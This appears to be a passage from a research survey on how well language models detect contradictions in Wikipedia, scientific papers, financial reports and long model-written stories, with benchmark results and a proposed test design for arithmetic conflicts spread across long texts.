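Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE and human annotators to build WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts, 331 of which (35%) conflict with something else in Wikipedia. This share is much higher than in Wikipedia as a whole because the researchers selected facts that were likely to conflict.

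Of the 331 contradictions, 54.7% are numerical. The figures differ by one unit, often a year, in 23.0% of the 331 and by more in 31.7%. In a typical date conflict, one article gives 1515 as the year a French nobleman became Duke of Châtellerault, while a table in another gives 1492 as the year the title was created.

CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, had the best AUROC on the test half of WikiCollide, at 75.1 out of 100. Causes of false alarms included two people with the same name, rounded numbers, and figures from different dates. Such a system may help people more than its score suggests. In a trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice.

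These conflicts also affect factual precision, which assumes that the reference source is consistent. Semnani and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on it. An evaluator could label those claims either way, depending on which article the search finds.

Scientific papers are another source of real errors. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects 384 confirmed inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, found by searching 18,009 peer reviews. Many of the inconsistencies are between a figure and the text, or within one figure. The test has multiple-choice questions about what the inconsistency is, how to fix it, and which two elements conflict.

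The best of 21 models on PRISMM-Bench, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, averaged 53.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this score may come from clues in the answer options. In an early version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 57.6% of the inconsistencies without seeing any of the paper. After the researchers rewrote the options in a uniform format, this fell to 34.0%. The models are also told that an inconsistency exists, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

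### Longer texts and the contradictions that models write

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures contradictions in text written by models. The models wrote stories from 2,000 prompts, each asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on o4-mini then looked for 19 kinds of error, including quantities that don't match.

GPT-5 did best, with 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in 88,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and MiniMax-M1 had 3.447. Mismatched quantities were separated by an average of about 24% of the story's length, which is more than 2,000 words in a 9,000-word story.

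The true rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. In a trial on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55% of them, while two professional novelists found 17%. Its precision was 88%, which implies about 72 alarms that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. Some of those may have been real mistakes that nobody planted, since the stories were written by a version of Qwen3 whose ordinary stories average 0.27 reported errors each. Any benchmark with planted errors can penalize a detector for finding a real mistake that wasn't planted.

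Li and colleagues report that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per thousand words would stay about the same. But *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models had lower error rates at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

Contradictions are harder to count in much longer stories. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a judge model read complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words. The judge found an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions per story, so the rate per 10,000 words fell by about half between the shortest and longest stories. They attribute this drop to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

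Their solution is to have the judge report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still comparing those words with everything before them. The rates per 10,000 words then look quite different:

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
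| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The models wrote one chapter at a time. In the "summary" columns, they rewrote a summary of the story after each chapter. In the "record" columns, they kept a structured list of characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and could look up earlier chapters. The record made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words but clearly helped both models at 100,000.

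The rates rise surprisingly little with length. In a 10,000-word story, a sentence has on average 5,000 earlier words to contradict. In the last part of a 100,000-word story, it has about 95,000, or 19 times as many. If every earlier statement were equally likely to cause a conflict, the rate would be 19 times as high, but it is only 1.1 to 1.4 times as high. Perhaps a new sentence usually depends on only a few earlier facts. The judge may also miss distant conflicts, though Wan and Chen planted explicit contradictions in long stories and found no drop in the share it caught.

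Rates from different studies are not comparable, because a judge's instructions can greatly change how many contradictions it reports. In a test on 20 stories of 10,000 words each, the original instructions limited the judge to contradictions that came after a marker, but the stories had no marker. Marking every chapter as relevant nearly tripled the number of contradictions reported, with little change in precision, and raised the share of confirmed errors that the judge found from about 38% to 91%.

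Detectors also do worse on long documents that people wrote. On PRISMM-Bench, GPT-5 identified 64% of the inconsistencies when given the relevant excerpts, 58% when given whole pages and 47% when given whole papers. On FinED-Bench, the best F1 was 60 for industry research reports, which are short, and 10 for bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. PRISMM-Bench is better evidence that length itself matters, because it uses the same inconsistencies at each length, while prospectuses may be harder for other reasons too.

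Judges therefore need to be tested on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) provides such a test, using outputs that average more than 9,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of judges typically used fewer than 500. Among other things, the judge must assess whether different sections are consistent with each other.

### Conflicts that need three or more numbers

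None of these benchmarks adequately tests for figures that conflict only in combination, like those for the three age groups. The checker for model-written stories compares passages two at a time, and VeriSpec looks for pairs of rules. QXR can find conflicts larger than a pair, but the conflicts planted in its VitaminC test were all pairs. In WikiCollide, several passages can together contradict a fact, and some examples require a calculation, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many.

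FinED-Bench comes closest with its calculation errors. In one example, a company report lists annual demand for hip joints as 285,995 units, split into 102,264, 173,303 and 10,428. The planted error changes the last figure to 1,042, so the parts add up to 9,386 less than the total. Any three of the four numbers could be true together, so a pairwise check would miss the error.

Only about 167 of the 4,123 errors seem to be calculation errors, judging by the recall scores of several models, which are multiples of 1/167. The GRIM test uses the same reasoning. GPT-4o's score of 22.22% doesn't fit that number, so it may come from a smaller sample. The researchers planted these errors in single paragraphs that contained more than three numbers, which tests whether a model can check a sum, but not whether it can find the relevant figures when they are pages apart.

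The paper on FinED-Bench contains a conflict of this more difficult kind. Its instructions to annotators allow at most four errors per document, so its 973 documents could have at most 3,892 errors, but the paper reports 4,123. Noticing the conflict requires combining the cap, the number of documents and the error total, and the cap appears only in an appendix. The annotators may have made exceptions to the cap.

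Lin and colleagues tested conflicts among several claims, using short lists of spatial relations between invented places. GPT-4o recognised 15% of the lists as contradictory and o4-mini recognised 99%, so reasoning models may detect such conflicts easily when all the claims are together. But all 380 lists were contradictory, so a model that called every list inconsistent would have scored 100%.

None of these papers proposes a test for arithmetic conflicts spread across a long text, so the following design is an inference from their weaknesses. It would need:

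- Minimal conflicting sets of three to six figures, in different paragraphs and units. A solver would confirm each set.
- A consistent twin for every inconsistent page. The invented country that stayed level for two centuries could appear once with 70% of girls surviving and births three years apart, and once with 40% surviving and births four years apart, which gives almost no growth.
- Pages with figures that only seem to conflict, such as the crude and refined marriage rates, or shares that add up to 99% because of rounding.
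- Several versions of each page, with the same figures and different amounts of unrelated text between them. This would separate the effect of length from that of the arithmetic.
- Ordinary pages that models wrote without any planted errors. People would have to check a random sample of the pages that the detector passed as well as those it flagged, since otherwise nobody could estimate recall.

The answer key should list every minimal conflicting set without labeling any one figure as false. A detector would get full credit for returning all the figures in a set, together with a calculation that code can confirm.

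The test would also need many consistent pages. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% per page would have a 5% chance of raising no alarm on 300 consistent pages (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). Raising no alarms on 300 such pages would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. If 1 page in 100 contained a conflict, a 1% rate would still produce about as many false alarms as correct ones.
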